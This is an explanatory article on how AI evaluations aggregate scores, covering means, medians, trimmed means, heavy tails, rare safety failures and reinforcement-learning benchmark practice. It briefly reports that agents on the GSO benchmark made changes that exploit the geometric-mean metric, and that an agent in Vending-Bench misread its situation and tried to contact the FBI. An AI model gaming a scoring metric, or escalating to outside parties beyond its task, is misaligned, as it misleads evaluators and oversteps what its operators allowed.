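# When AI evaluations should discard outliers and when they should focus on them

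## What happens to a rare extreme result when scores are averaged?

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, or what harm it might do, by giving it tasks and scoring its attempts. A task may be an exam question, a software bug to fix or a simulated shop to manage for a month. In a safety evaluation, it may be a request for dangerous information or a situation in which the system could do damage. Because a language model's output is partly random, evaluators tend to repeat each task several times. They then reduce the hundreds or thousands of results to one or two numbers for a leaderboard or a safety report.

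A run is one attempt by an AI system at one task, and it yields one result. An aggregate is a single number computed from many results. The most familiar aggregate is the mean, which is the sum of the results divided by their number. The median is the middle result when the results are sorted by size, or the point halfway between the middle two if the count is even. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the sorted results at each end and averages the rest. The interquartile mean (IQM), a version that recurs in AI research, leaves out the top and bottom quarters.

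These aggregates are often close, and then it hardly matters which one a benchmark reports. They diverge when a few results are far from the rest.

Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a long job through many actions of its own, runs an online shop ten times. It earns $100 in each of nine runs and $9,100 in the tenth. The mean is $1,000, although no run earned close to that. The median is $100, and so is the IQM, because it excludes the top quarter of results, where the $9,100 run falls. Someone who runs the agent once will most likely earn $100, while someone who runs ten copies and keeps all the earnings has $10,000, 91% of it from a single run.

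Suppose an agent does office work for a hospital in a safety test of 10,000 runs. It wipes the patient records in one run and does no harm in the other 9,999. If a harmless run scores 0 and a catastrophe scores 1, the median is zero. The interquartile mean (IQM) is also zero, because it leaves out the 2,500 lowest and 2,500 highest scores, including the catastrophe. The IQM would stay at zero until the 2,501st catastrophe, and the median until the 5,000th. The mean is 0.0001, but the result would still appear as "100.0% safe" in a report that rounds to one decimal place. With one catastrophe per 10,000 runs, a system that handled a million such jobs a day would wipe records about a hundred times a day.

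The median gives no weight to the size of the odd result in either the shop or the hospital. Most people's first reaction is still that the mean misleads about the shop and the median misleads about the hospital, because they want to use the number for a different purpose in each case.

### The same problem in published benchmarks

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 AI models $80,000 each in simulated capital to run a cross-border trading business, ten times per model, and ranked them by mean final net worth. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with $188,488, but it lost money in one of its ten runs. Four lower-ranked models never lost money, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second with a mean of about $169,000. A buyer who could not survive a loss might well prefer GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences between repeated runs of the same model made up 35% of all the variation in scores, and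 the paper concludes that reliability is part of business ability, not just an error bar around the average.

In an older benchmark, which model ranks first depends on how the runs are summarized. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had each model run a simulated vending machine five times, starting with $500 each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 and o3-mini $906.86, but the business grew in four of o3-mini's runs and only three of Sonnet's. In Sonnet's shortest run, the model wrongly believed that its stock had arrived, announced that it was closing the business, and tried to contact the FBI when it was still charged the daily fee.

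Backlund and Petersson reported each model's worst run ($476 for Sonnet) beside its mean. The successor benchmark has one headline figure, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as the money balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Readers can't tell from that average alone how much an agent's results varied between runs.

### What an aggregate estimates

The results of a test are a sample from a distribution, which consists of every result the system might produce and its probability. A quantile is the value below which a given share of results falls. The median is the 50% quantile, and the 10% quantile of the shop's earnings is the amount the agent fails to reach in one run out of ten. A tail is either extreme end of the distribution, good or bad. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme results are common or large enough to dominate sums and averages.

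Extreme values can pull the mean far from the centre of a distribution. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, demonstrates this with 10,000 random draws from the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric curve with a single peak and very heavy tails. The median of the draws is −0.016, close to the centre, but their mean is 3.70, well above the vast majority of them. The largest draw is around 89,000 and by itself adds 8.9 to the mean. Taking more draws doesn't help, because the mean of a large sample from this distribution is as erratic as a single draw.

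On a benchmark that scores each run as 0 or 1, one run in 10,000 can move the mean by at most 0.0001, whatever happened in it. Scores in dollars have no such limit. Suppose the test measures harm in dollars and the hospital's lost records cost $50 million. That one run raises the mean harm to $5,000 per run, while the median stays at zero. How far an outlier can pull the mean therefore depends on the scale evaluators choose before they aggregate the scores.

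Statisticians call the median and the IQM robust because a small share of extreme results can move them only a little. This makes them steadier than the mean, but they estimate a different target quantity. The target quantity, usually called the estimand, is the property of the whole distribution that an aggregate should estimate. The mean of the shop runs estimates the agent's long-run average earnings per run, and the median estimates the level that half of all runs do not exceed. NIST finds no obvious answer to which measure is more meaningful for lopsided distributions.

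*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) argues that the same agent runs can support a score for success on the tasks in the test, a score for success on a different mix of tasks, or a score that trades success against cost, and that a ranking under one of these does not carry over to the others. Even a plain average typically gives each test item the same weight, which amounts to treating every item as equally valuable, as Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026).

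### Faults, real successes and real failures

An outlier is a result far from most others. Neither this definition nor the usual tests for outliers take into account where the result came from. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?* describes a common rule based on the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles. A result is flagged as extreme if it lies more than three times that gap below the 25% quantile or above the 75% quantile. In both the shop and the hospital examples, the two quantiles are equal, so the gap is zero and the rule flags both the $9,100 run and the wiped records. It would also flag a run that earned $101. NIST therefore advises analysts to find out why an outlier appeared, and whether similar values are likely to appear again, before they consider removing it.

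Sometimes a faulty measurement causes the extreme result, such as when a clock sticks, a server crashes, or the scoring program misreads an answer. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) contains a likely example. One run took 4,009 seconds, more than an hour, probably because the software serving the model had locked up. That run alone raised the set-up's standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 17.31 seconds to 368.80. Without it, the set-up was about as steady as the multi-agent system in the same experiment, which had a standard deviation of 17.32 seconds.

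Removing the run looks reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the analysis's claim that the absence of lock-ups in the multi-agent system is a sign of better fault tolerance. If the test machinery caused the lock-up by accident, the multi-agent system was just lucky to avoid it. If the lock-up comes from the set-up being tested, users will encounter it too, and the 4,009 seconds should stay in the average.

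Sometimes a rare success is real. The shop agent may have found a product that sold very well, with correct accounts and no trick. Deleting that result would understate what ten shops earn. Whether it should dominate the score depends on whether the owner can expect it again and whether anyone can make ten attempts and keep the best.

A robust summary treats real but rare failures like any other outliers, though people usually care about these failures because even one may be too many. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that an average success rate cannot separate a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files, since both count as one failed task. They score agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but average only the first three into an overall figure. They leave safety out because violations are "a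 *tail phenomenon*", and give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

A separate safety score shows rare violations more clearly than an overall score would. The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in one task out of a hundred scores 0.99. If safety were instead one of four equally weighted parts of an overall score, the same agent would lose only a quarter of a percentage point. But the separate score is still an average, so an agent with low-severity violations (which count 0.25) in four tasks out of a hundred also scores 0.99.

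### Runs, tasks, prompts and tests

So far, the outlier has been a single run. An outlier can also be a larger or smaller unit than a run, and discarding it then means something different.

A whole task can be the outlier. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, re-examined programs that learn to play Atari video games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Two of the programs scored above 50 on one game, *James Bond*. In a suite of 55 games, a score of 50 in one game and zeros everywhere else would give a mean of 0.91, the same as human-level play in fifty games and random play in five. Averaging over more runs dilutes a single lucky run, but it does not solve this problem, because a program that is superb at *James Bond* will do well at it every time. Dropping the game removes a real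 and repeatable skill from the score. The median has the opposite problem, as Agarwal and colleagues note, because a program could score zero on nearly half of the games without lowering it.

In safety testing, the outlier is often a prompt, the text that a user sends to the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assigned each prompt a probability of producing a harmful answer, here called its query risk, and found that much of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest query risk. Suppose 999 of 1,000 prompts never produce harm and one produces it half the time. The average query risk is 0.05%. A tester who collects one answer per prompt has a 50% chance of seeing no harm, while a user who knows the bad prompt gets a harmful answer about half the time. Discarding that prompt as unrepresentative would remove the only evidence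 of harm. Jones and colleagues add that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day.

Even a single run of one task may include several tests. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to make existing software faster and timed the result on a set of workloads. Suppose an agent makes one workload 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, a speedup of 0.1. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two speedups, is 10, which suggests a large improvement. But if each workload used to take one second, the pair now takes just over ten seconds instead of two. *GSO* found agents making changes that could exploit the geometric mean in this way, and used the harmonic mean instead (the number of tests divided by the sum of the inverse speedups). Here the harmonic mean is 0.2, which reflects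 the fivefold slowdown without discarding either result.

Because results are nested in this way, evaluators usually aggregate more than once, and an early step can discard information that a later step needs. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), first combines the repeated runs of each test item and then combines the items, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* describes. By default, it takes the mean of the repeated runs. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists alternatives, including the median, the maximum, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k). Suppose a model answers a prompt five times, and the one harmful answer scores 1 while the others score 0. The prompt's combined score is 0.2 with the mean, 1 with the maximum and 0 with the median. If the median is used, no method of combining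 scores across prompts can recover the harmful answer, even one that is sensitive to extreme scores.

### Which decision the number serves

Which of these numbers to publish depends on the decision readers need to make, so the statistics cannot settle it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) asks practitioners to specify what they want a score or ranking to mean before looking for the sources of uncertainty that stand in the way. For outliers, this means asking whether extreme results bear on the decision. An investor who will open hundreds of shops and pool the takings needs the mean, including the $9,100 run if the money was real. A shopkeeper who will open one shop and must pay the rent from its takings learns more from the median or a low quantile. The hospital, which has to decide whether to give the agent access to its records at all, needs the count of catastrophes and an account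 of what happened in each. It may also want a measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result within a stated worst share of runs.

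## What do the median and the trimmed mean measure, and what do they leave out?

Statisticians developed the theory of robust summaries in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly to protect their conclusions from bad data. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports of "gross errors", such as copying mistakes and misplaced decimal points, and concluded that 5–10% of the values in an ordinary data set are wrong. AI evaluations have gross errors too, such as crashed servers and misgraded answers, and these don't help an evaluator measure how good a system is.

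### Contaminated data

The statistician John Tukey worried more about contamination that nobody would notice than about errors an analyst can often spot by eye, such as a misplaced decimal point. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) describes the model that Tukey studied in 1960, in which most results come from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a small share come from a second normal distribution with the same centre and three times the standard deviation.

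When the data are exactly normal, no estimate of the centre is more precise than the mean, but in Tukey's mixture the mean quickly loses precision. Efficiency measures this by comparing how many results two estimates need for the same precision. Hampel reports that with 10% contamination the mean is only about 70% efficient, so the best possible estimate would be as precise with about 70 results as the mean is with 100. Even the median is more precise than the mean at that level. A trimmed mean that drops 6% of the results at each end stays above roughly 95% efficiency at every level of contamination from zero to 10%. Light trimming therefore protects against contamination with little loss of precision, as long as the evaluator wants to know the centre of the good data.

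In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) considers Tukey's most decisive contribution to be his recognition that standard methods can fail badly when the data depart only slightly from the assumptions.

Hampel gives an example from a sleep experiment that textbooks had long presented as normally distributed data. In ten patients, one drug gave between 0 and 4.6 more hours of sleep than another. The highest value was far above the next highest, 2.4. The mean difference is 1.58 hours, the median is 1.30, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 20% of values, is 1.33. The 95% confidence interval for the trimmed mean runs from 0.87 to 1.79 hours, about half as wide as the interval for the mean (0.70 to 2.46).

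Hampel set aside the medical question of where the 4.6 came from, but the choice of aggregate depends on the answer. If someone recorded the number wrongly, 1.3 hours is the better estimate. If about one patient in ten really gains that much, the trimmed mean leaves out the patient who benefited most.

### How far extreme results can move an aggregate

An aggregate's breakdown point is the smallest share of wrong results that can move it arbitrarily far from its correct value. The mean's is zero, because a single wrong result can shift it by any amount. The median's is 50%, and the interquartile mean's is 25%, the share it trims at each end. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes that 50% is the highest possible breakdown point for any measure of the centre that shifts by the same amount as the data.

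A high breakdown point is an advantage only if the extreme results are errors. In the hospital example, the IQM's breakdown point of 25% is why the score would stay at zero even if 2,500 of 10,000 runs wiped patient databases. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point a very rough notion because it does not depend on the distribution of the data. Huber, who helped establish the concept, warns that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is as foolish as uncritically using a method with one below 5%.

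Hampel's influence function gives finer detail. Start with a distribution F, mix in a tiny share ε of results that all equal x, and divide the resulting change in the aggregate T by ε:

IF(x) = limit, as ε approaches 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

Here δₓ is the distribution that always gives x. Adding one result at x to a sample of n results moves the aggregate by about IF(x)/n.

For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the influence function of the mean is x, so it grows without limit. For the median, it is about 1.25 for any positive x and −1.25 for any negative x. For the IQM, it rises to about 1.35 at the upper edge of the middle half and stays there. Adding a result of 10 to 1,000 others therefore raises the mean by about 0.01 and the median and IQM by a little over 0.001. Adding a result of 1,000 would raise the mean by about 1, but it would raise the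 median and IQM by no more than the result of 10 did.

On continuous data, one more result on the high side changes the median and the trimmed mean, but the size of the change doesn't depend on how high the result is. Tukey had hoped to get this effect with Winsorizing, which replaces each extreme result with the nearest result that is not extreme. Huber writes that, a few years later, plain trimming turned out to do what Winsorizing was supposed to do.

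### Efficiency, and the target behind it

Sarkar (2024) compared the aggregates by simulation in *Efficiency and Robustness of Estimators*. For each of three distributions, Sarkar drew 5,000 results, calculated every aggregate, and repeated this 10,000 times. Sarkar divided the mean's average squared error by that of each alternative, so a figure above 100% means the alternative had less error than the mean.

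| Distribution of results | Median | 25% trimmed mean (IQM) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 87% |
| Heavier-tailed (t distribution, 5 degrees of freedom) | 95% | 121% |
| Normal with 1% contamination | 1,748% | 1,970% |

The 87% is slightly high by chance, as the theoretical value for large samples is about 84%. The t distribution is symmetric with a single peak, like the normal, but extreme results are more common. Its tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom fall. With one degree of freedom, as Cook (2009) notes in *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median*, it becomes the Cauchy distribution, whose sample mean does not converge as the sample grows.

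The mean's very large error in the last row depends on where error is measured from. In that simulation, 99% of results come from a normal distribution centred on 170 and 1% from a wider one centred on 80. Sarkar measured every error from 170, which is right if the low results are faults.

Suppose instead that the low scores are real, and that an agent usually scores 170 but scores 80 on a bad day. Its true average is then 169.1. With the same data and formulas, the mean is now about 17 times as efficient as the median at estimating the true average, almost exactly the reverse of the result in the table.

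### Lopsided results

When a distribution is symmetric, its mean, median and trimmed mean are equal, so it makes sense to ask which aggregate estimates that shared value best. Oja (2012) points out in *Descriptive statistics for nonparametric models. The impact of some Erich Lehmann's papers* that the comparison loses this justification when the distribution is asymmetric. Money, time and damage usually have asymmetric distributions, because they can't fall below zero but can go very high.

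The lognormal distribution is a standard model for such quantities. A result is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. Suppose an agent's earnings are lognormal with a median of 1, and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. The mean is then e², or about 7.39, and the interquartile mean is about 1.31.

These numbers are far apart because a few runs earn most of the money. About 84% of runs earn less than the mean. The top quarter of runs, which the IQM discards, earns 91% of the total, and the top 1% earns 37%. More runs will not close the gap, because they only make the IQM a more precise estimate of 1.31.

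The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent earns 2 every time. It has the higher median and IQM, and it is the better choice for someone who will run an agent once and needs to earn at least 1.5. But the first agent is worth more than three times as much to someone who will run thousands of copies and pool the earnings.

The median and the IQM give more stable estimates than the mean. An evaluator would need roughly 5,400 runs of the lognormal agent to bring the typical error of the sample mean down to 10% of the true mean, but only about 630 runs to estimate the median with the same relative precision. This saves money when each run is expensive, and steadier scores from few runs were a large part of the case for the IQM in reinforcement learning. But the median and the IQM need fewer runs because they measure something easier to estimate than the mean.

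Hampel wrote in the survey that robust methods do not apply when the members of a population really do differ widely and the analyst wants their expected value, as with incomes. In such cases, Hampel thought the analyst could only find a suitable model for the distribution, truncate it where that is allowed, or take great care with the tails and otherwise "hope and pray".

According to Oja, Peter Bickel and Erich Lehmann introduced the idea of first defining the property of the population that matters and then estimating it with the corresponding property of the sample. *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location* (Bickel and Lehmann, 1975) sets out requirements for any measure of location. If one distribution tends to give larger results than another at every level, its measure must not be smaller. If every result doubles, or rises by 10, the measure must do the same.

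The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all meet both conditions, so the conditions don't determine which one an evaluator should choose. Bickel and Lehmann favoured trimmed means because, of the three classes of measure they examined, only trimmed means and some close relatives were both robust and guaranteed to be highly efficient relative to the mean, whatever the distribution. Efficiency here refers to how steadily each aggregate estimates its own target, so a highly efficient trimmed mean can still be far from the mean, as in the lognormal case.

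*The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean* (Stigler, 1973) proves that the usual bell-curve approximation for a trimmed mean's error fails if the cut falls in a gap between possible results. Suppose an agent scores 0 in exactly a quarter of its runs and 90 in the rest. In a sample of 100 runs with 20 zeros, the IQM is 90. In a sample with 30 zeros, five of them end up in the middle half and the IQM is 81. The errors are all downward, so an ordinary symmetric error bar would misrepresent them. This problem can affect agent benchmarks in which runs either collapse early or go well.

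Huber reports that Tukey advised routinely calculating both classical and robust summaries, and thinking hard when they differ enough to matter. For the lognormal agent, they would differ by a factor of more than five, which should prompt the evaluator to check whether the top quarter of runs are real.

### Estimating the mean more reliably

An evaluator who wants the mean may still distrust the sample average, because one extreme result can move it far from the true mean. Newer methods address this problem without permanently changing what is being estimated.

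Lugosi and Mendelson survey ways to estimate the mean of heavy-tailed data in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019). They judge an estimate by the error it exceeds only with some small probability δ, which is a stricter test than the average squared error. Olivier Catoni's *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010) had explained why the choice of test matters. No estimator has a lower worst-case average squared error than the sample mean, but the sample mean is prone to large errors when the data are not normal.

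The simplest alternative is the median-of-means. The evaluator divides the n results at random into k equal blocks, takes the mean of each block, and reports the median of those k means. An extreme result can distort the mean of its block, but a few distorted means have little effect on the median.

To prove this, let σ be the standard deviation of the results and m the number of results in each block. The mean of one block then has a standard deviation of σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance (the square of the standard deviation), a block mean has at least a 75% chance of lying within 2σ/√m of the true mean. The median of the block means can be further off than that only if at least half of the block means are. Since each has at most a 25% chance of being that far off, the probability that at least half of them are is at most e^(−k/8),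 which shrinks very fast as the number of blocks, k, grows.

If k is 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up, the error is at most σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. The best general guarantee for the plain mean is essentially σ√(1/(nδ)). The table gives both guarantees as multiples of σ/√n.

| Accepted chance of a larger error | Plain mean | Median-of-means |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 15 |
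| One in a million | 1,000 | 21 |

At the usual 95% confidence level, the plain mean has a better guarantee than median-of-means. Median-of-means is better only when an evaluator needs much higher confidence, for instance because an automated system makes thousands of comparisons and even rare misses will occur. The figures in the table are worst cases. On normally distributed data, the plain mean is much more accurate than its figure in the table, and no estimator improves on it.

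The blocks have to be large enough to contain a proportionate share of extreme results. Suppose one in ten of the shop agent's runs earns $9,100 and the others earn $100, so the true mean is $1,000. With ten runs in five pairs, and one high-earning run among them, four pairs average $100, so the median-of-means is $100, the same as the ordinary median. With 5,600 runs in 56 blocks of 100, a typical block contains about ten of the high-earning runs and averages close to $1,000, so the median-of-means is also close to $1,000.

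A trimmed mean can also converge to the true mean if the share of results it trims shrinks as the sample grows. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that splits the data into two halves of n results each. The evaluator uses the first half to set a lower and an upper cut-off, then averages the second half, replacing any result beyond a cut-off with that cut-off. The share of results beyond each cut-off is about 16 ln(8/δ)/(3n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 9σ√(ln(8/δ)/n).

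For a 0.1% chance of a larger error, this amounts to about 48 results at each end, regardless of the total. That is 4.8% of a half with 1,000 results and 0.05% of a half with 100,000. The lognormal agent's true mean is 7.39, and its clipped average would centre on about 4.1 in the first case and 7.0 in the second. The IQM discards half of all results at any sample size and stays at 1.31.

The sample mean is the value from which all deviations add up to zero. Catoni's own estimator replaces each deviation with a function of it that grows only logarithmically when the deviation is large, then finds the value that makes these replacements add up to zero. Distant results still affect the estimate, but much less than in proportion to their distance. This estimator has the tightest guarantee of the three, but its basic form requires the evaluator to know the variance or an upper limit on it.

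All these guarantees assume independent results from one distribution with a finite variance. The evaluator must also choose the confidence level beforehand, because the number of blocks or the amount of trimming depends on it. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that, without further assumptions, no single estimator can achieve this kind of accuracy at widely different confidence levels.

### Tails that the sample never reached

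In the cases so far, the data included extreme results and the evaluator had to decide what to do with them, but often the data don't include them in the first place.

Suppose a system causes a loss of 1,000,000 with probability one in a million and otherwise causes no loss. Its mean loss is 1 per run. In about 99.9% of tests with 1,000 runs, no loss occurs and the sample mean is 0. In almost all of the remaining tests, there is one loss and the sample mean is 1,000. The sample mean is correct on average across all possible tests, but it is never close to 1 in a single test of this size. Even a test with a million runs would have a 37% chance of missing the loss.

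Even when no results have been discarded, the mean, the median, the IQM and the median-of-means are all zero in the typical test, so Tukey's comparison between classical and robust summaries shows no discrepancy. The sample standard deviation is also zero, so an error bar calculated from it has no width.

A milder form of the problem affects the lognormal agent. In ten runs, there is a 90% chance that no result comes from the top 1% of the distribution, which accounts for 37% of the earnings. Samples without such a result average about 4.7, well below the distribution's mean of 7.39. Small samples from a distribution with a long upper tail usually underestimate its mean, which is dangerous when the values are losses.

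No estimator can get around this. Lugosi and Mendelson prove it with two distributions that both give 0 in nearly every run. With the same small probability, the first gives a large positive number and the second an equally large negative one. If the rare result does not occur in the sample, the data from the two are identical, so any estimator must return the same answer for both, although their means differ. From this they derive that, for any estimator, some distribution with standard deviation σ makes the error over n runs exceed σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. The median-of-means comes within a constant factor of this bound. To learn more about the unseen part of the tail, an evaluator has to assume something about its shape, as extreme value theory does, or run tests designed to find the rare failures.

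### When averages settle too slowly

Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) focuses on preasymptotics, its term for how averages behave at the sample sizes people actually have. By the law of large numbers, the sample mean approaches the true mean, if one exists, as the sample grows. But for a fat-tailed, or heavy-tailed, distribution, getting close to the true mean may take far more data than anyone will ever collect.

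The theorems in Lugosi and Mendelson's survey quantify how slow this can be. If the variance is finite, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many runs. Some distributions have a finite mean but an infinite variance, because their extreme results are so large that the average squared deviation grows without limit as runs are added. If deviations have a finite average only when each is raised to a power of at most 1.5, instead of 2, halving the error takes eight times as many runs. If the limit is 1.1, it takes about 2,000 times as many. Median-of-means achieves these rates, and no estimator can improve on them for every distribution of that kind.

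The same theorems limit Taleb's argument. Even when the tails are heavy, a moderate number of runs gives a firm guarantee on the accuracy of the estimated mean, provided the variance is finite and not too large. A benchmark that scores every run between 0 and 1 can't have infinite variance, since the standard deviation of such scores is at most 0.5. The argument applies most strongly to open-ended quantities, such as profit, running time and the cost of an accident. Even there, a simulated shop with a limited number of customers has a ceiling on its profit and therefore a finite variance.

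But even when the variance is finite, the guarantee may be too loose to be useful if the result that matters is rare. In the hospital example, where the agent wipes the records once in 10,000 runs, the standard deviation is 0.01. After 10,000 runs, the median-of-means has at most a 0.1% chance of missing the true rate by more than about 0.0015. That margin is 15 times the rate itself, so even an estimate of zero would fall within it. For the one-in-a-million loss, the guarantee after 1,000 runs allows an error of up to about 470 when the true value is 1.

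## Why did reinforcement learning adopt a trimmed mean, and what did it hide?

Much of the interquartile mean's use in AI evaluation goes back to reinforcement learning, the field in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Researchers there compare learning algorithms on suites of video games and simulated control tasks. A run usually means training a new program from scratch on one task and then scoring it, which takes a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of more than 1,000 days of processor time for five runs on each of the 50-odd games in the standard Atari benchmark. Researchers commonly do between three and ten runs per task. With so little data, they wanted an aggregate score that one unusual game or unlucky run could not change much.

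### Why a few games dominated the mean

Atari games award points on very different scales, so researchers convert the points before they average them. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the usual formula:

normalised score = (program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

The normalised score has no upper limit. If random play earns 30 points in a game, a human earns 300 and a program earns 13,530, the program's normalised score is 50. Each extra point raises the normalised score more in games where humans do little better than random play, because the score is divided by the gap between the two.

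A score measured against human play partly reflects the choice of humans as the baseline. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues point out that a human player has to watch a screen and move a controller, with a delay at each step. A program that beats humans by several orders of magnitude may do so simply because it faces fewer constraints.

A game with very high scores, such as those above 50 on *James Bond*, can dominate the mean. Changing the scale sometimes solves this without trimming. On Procgen, a suite of 16 games, researchers had been dividing scores by those of an older algorithm called PPO, which let a small fraction of the games dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend rescaling between each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead, which keeps scores below 1. Atari researchers mostly kept the human scale and, on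 the smaller Atari 100k benchmark, reported the median over games.

### Medians that needed 50 to 100 runs

Atari 100k gives a program two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most published results used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from those 100 to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported.

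The medians varied so much that some published scores were far above or below their expected values. The published scores put OTR ahead of DER, while the larger data set suggests that DER is better. The 95% confidence interval for the median became reasonably narrow only at about 50 to 100 runs, and few research groups have the budget for that many.

Another test compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores had been raised artificially. Detecting a 25% improvement with the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. With the copy's scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by as much as 20%.

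The median is unsteady here because it depends on the exact scores of only two games. Researchers average each game's runs, rank the 26 averages, and take the value halfway between the 13th and 14th. The other 24 games affect the result only by which side of the middle they are on.

With few runs, the sample median is also biased, meaning that it is wrong on average as well as noisy. Suppose a program plays three games. It always scores 0.5 on the first and 1.0 on the second, and it is equally likely to score 0 or 1.2 on the third. Its true average on the third game is 0.6, which is also the true median across the games. But with one run per game, the sample median is 0.5 when the third game goes badly and 1.0 when it goes well, which averages 0.75. The bias can be downward too. If the program always scored 0.2 and 0.7 on the first two games, the true median would still be 0.6, but the one-run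 median would average 0.45.

The size and direction of the bias depended strongly on the algorithm, so it doesn't cancel out when comparing two algorithms. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the 100-run value by 0.03, while SPR's average improvement over a version of DrQ was 0.08.

Some of the published comparisons selected extreme results before computing any aggregate, which was a more basic problem. CURL's reported score was the best of ten evaluations made during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the older DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

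### The interquartile mean and its companions

The interquartile mean (IQM), proposed as a replacement for the median, pools the scores of all runs on all games. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores. The IQM drops the 65 highest and the 65 lowest and averages the remaining 130. Because it uses the values of half the scores, it is steadier than the median, for the efficiency reasons given in the previous section. It also has much less bias. Going from 3 to 100 runs changed SPR's expected IQM by 0.006 and its expected median by 0.05.

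Agarwal and colleagues also asked researchers to publish intervals instead of single numbers, and proposed computing them with a stratified bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new set of runs from the existing ones with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. The draw is stratified, meaning it is done separately for each game, which keeps every game's share of the data fixed. The evaluator then computes the aggregate for the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting values is the interval.

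Pooling games also makes confidence intervals reliable with fewer runs. In the paper's checks, 95% intervals for a whole-suite aggregate contained the true value close to 95% of the time with 5 to 10 runs per game, while intervals for the mean of a single game needed at least 20 to 30. With three runs, even the suite-wide intervals were too narrow. These intervals reflect only how results might vary across new runs on the same games. When the bootstrap also resampled the games, to estimate how results might vary with a different selection, the intervals became much wider.

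For readers who care about reaching a certain level, "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposed the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1, or human level. A score of 50 counts the same as a score of 1, while a score of 0 counts as a full point of shortfall. In the earlier example of one score of 50 and 54 zeros, the mean was 0.91, but the optimality gap is 0.98. A program that always scored 0, the level of random play, would have a gap of 1. Unlike the IQM, which trims both tails, the optimality gap limits the credit for high scores but counts every failure in full.

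On the full-length Atari benchmark, with 55 games and usually five runs per game, the ranking of the algorithms changed between the median and the IQM, and again under the optimality gap. More recent algorithms typically had better medians and IQMs, but seemed to do worse on the games where programs were still below human level.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote that no single metric would be sufficient for judging progress. For readers interested in the hardest tasks, they suggested a further measure, the mean of the lowest 25% of runs, all of which the IQM discards.

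### Catastrophic runs in simple environments

Two years later, Patterson and colleagues described what that bottom quarter can contain. They trained many copies of DQN, the algorithm behind the first widely noticed Atari results, on small test problems that researchers have used for decades. On nearly every problem, a small share of the copies failed catastrophically. In Lunar Lander, where the program must land a spacecraft, some copies flew away and collected enormous penalties until the simulation cut them off. In every episode of Cliff World, some copies got stuck in a corner, and a few had learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

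The programs that failed had the same code and settings as the ones that succeeded, and differed only in their random starting values and the experience they collected. Dropping the failures before averaging would produce a steadier number, but Patterson and colleagues object that occasional failure is a property of DQN, so dropping them would be "simply ignoring its shortcomings". They compare this with experiments on rats in mazes, where scientists often exclude animals that perform poorly. Biologists can justify this because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a failed DQN run.

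They object only to some uses of the IQM. They find it most useful across collections of environments, and report that its creators told them this was the original purpose. Pong is nearly trivial for current programs and *Montezuma's Revenge* is nearly impossible without prior knowledge, so neither game helps much to tell two algorithms apart, and trimming across environments removes games like these. But when the IQM is applied to runs in one environment, it discards some of the results that a user of the algorithm would get.

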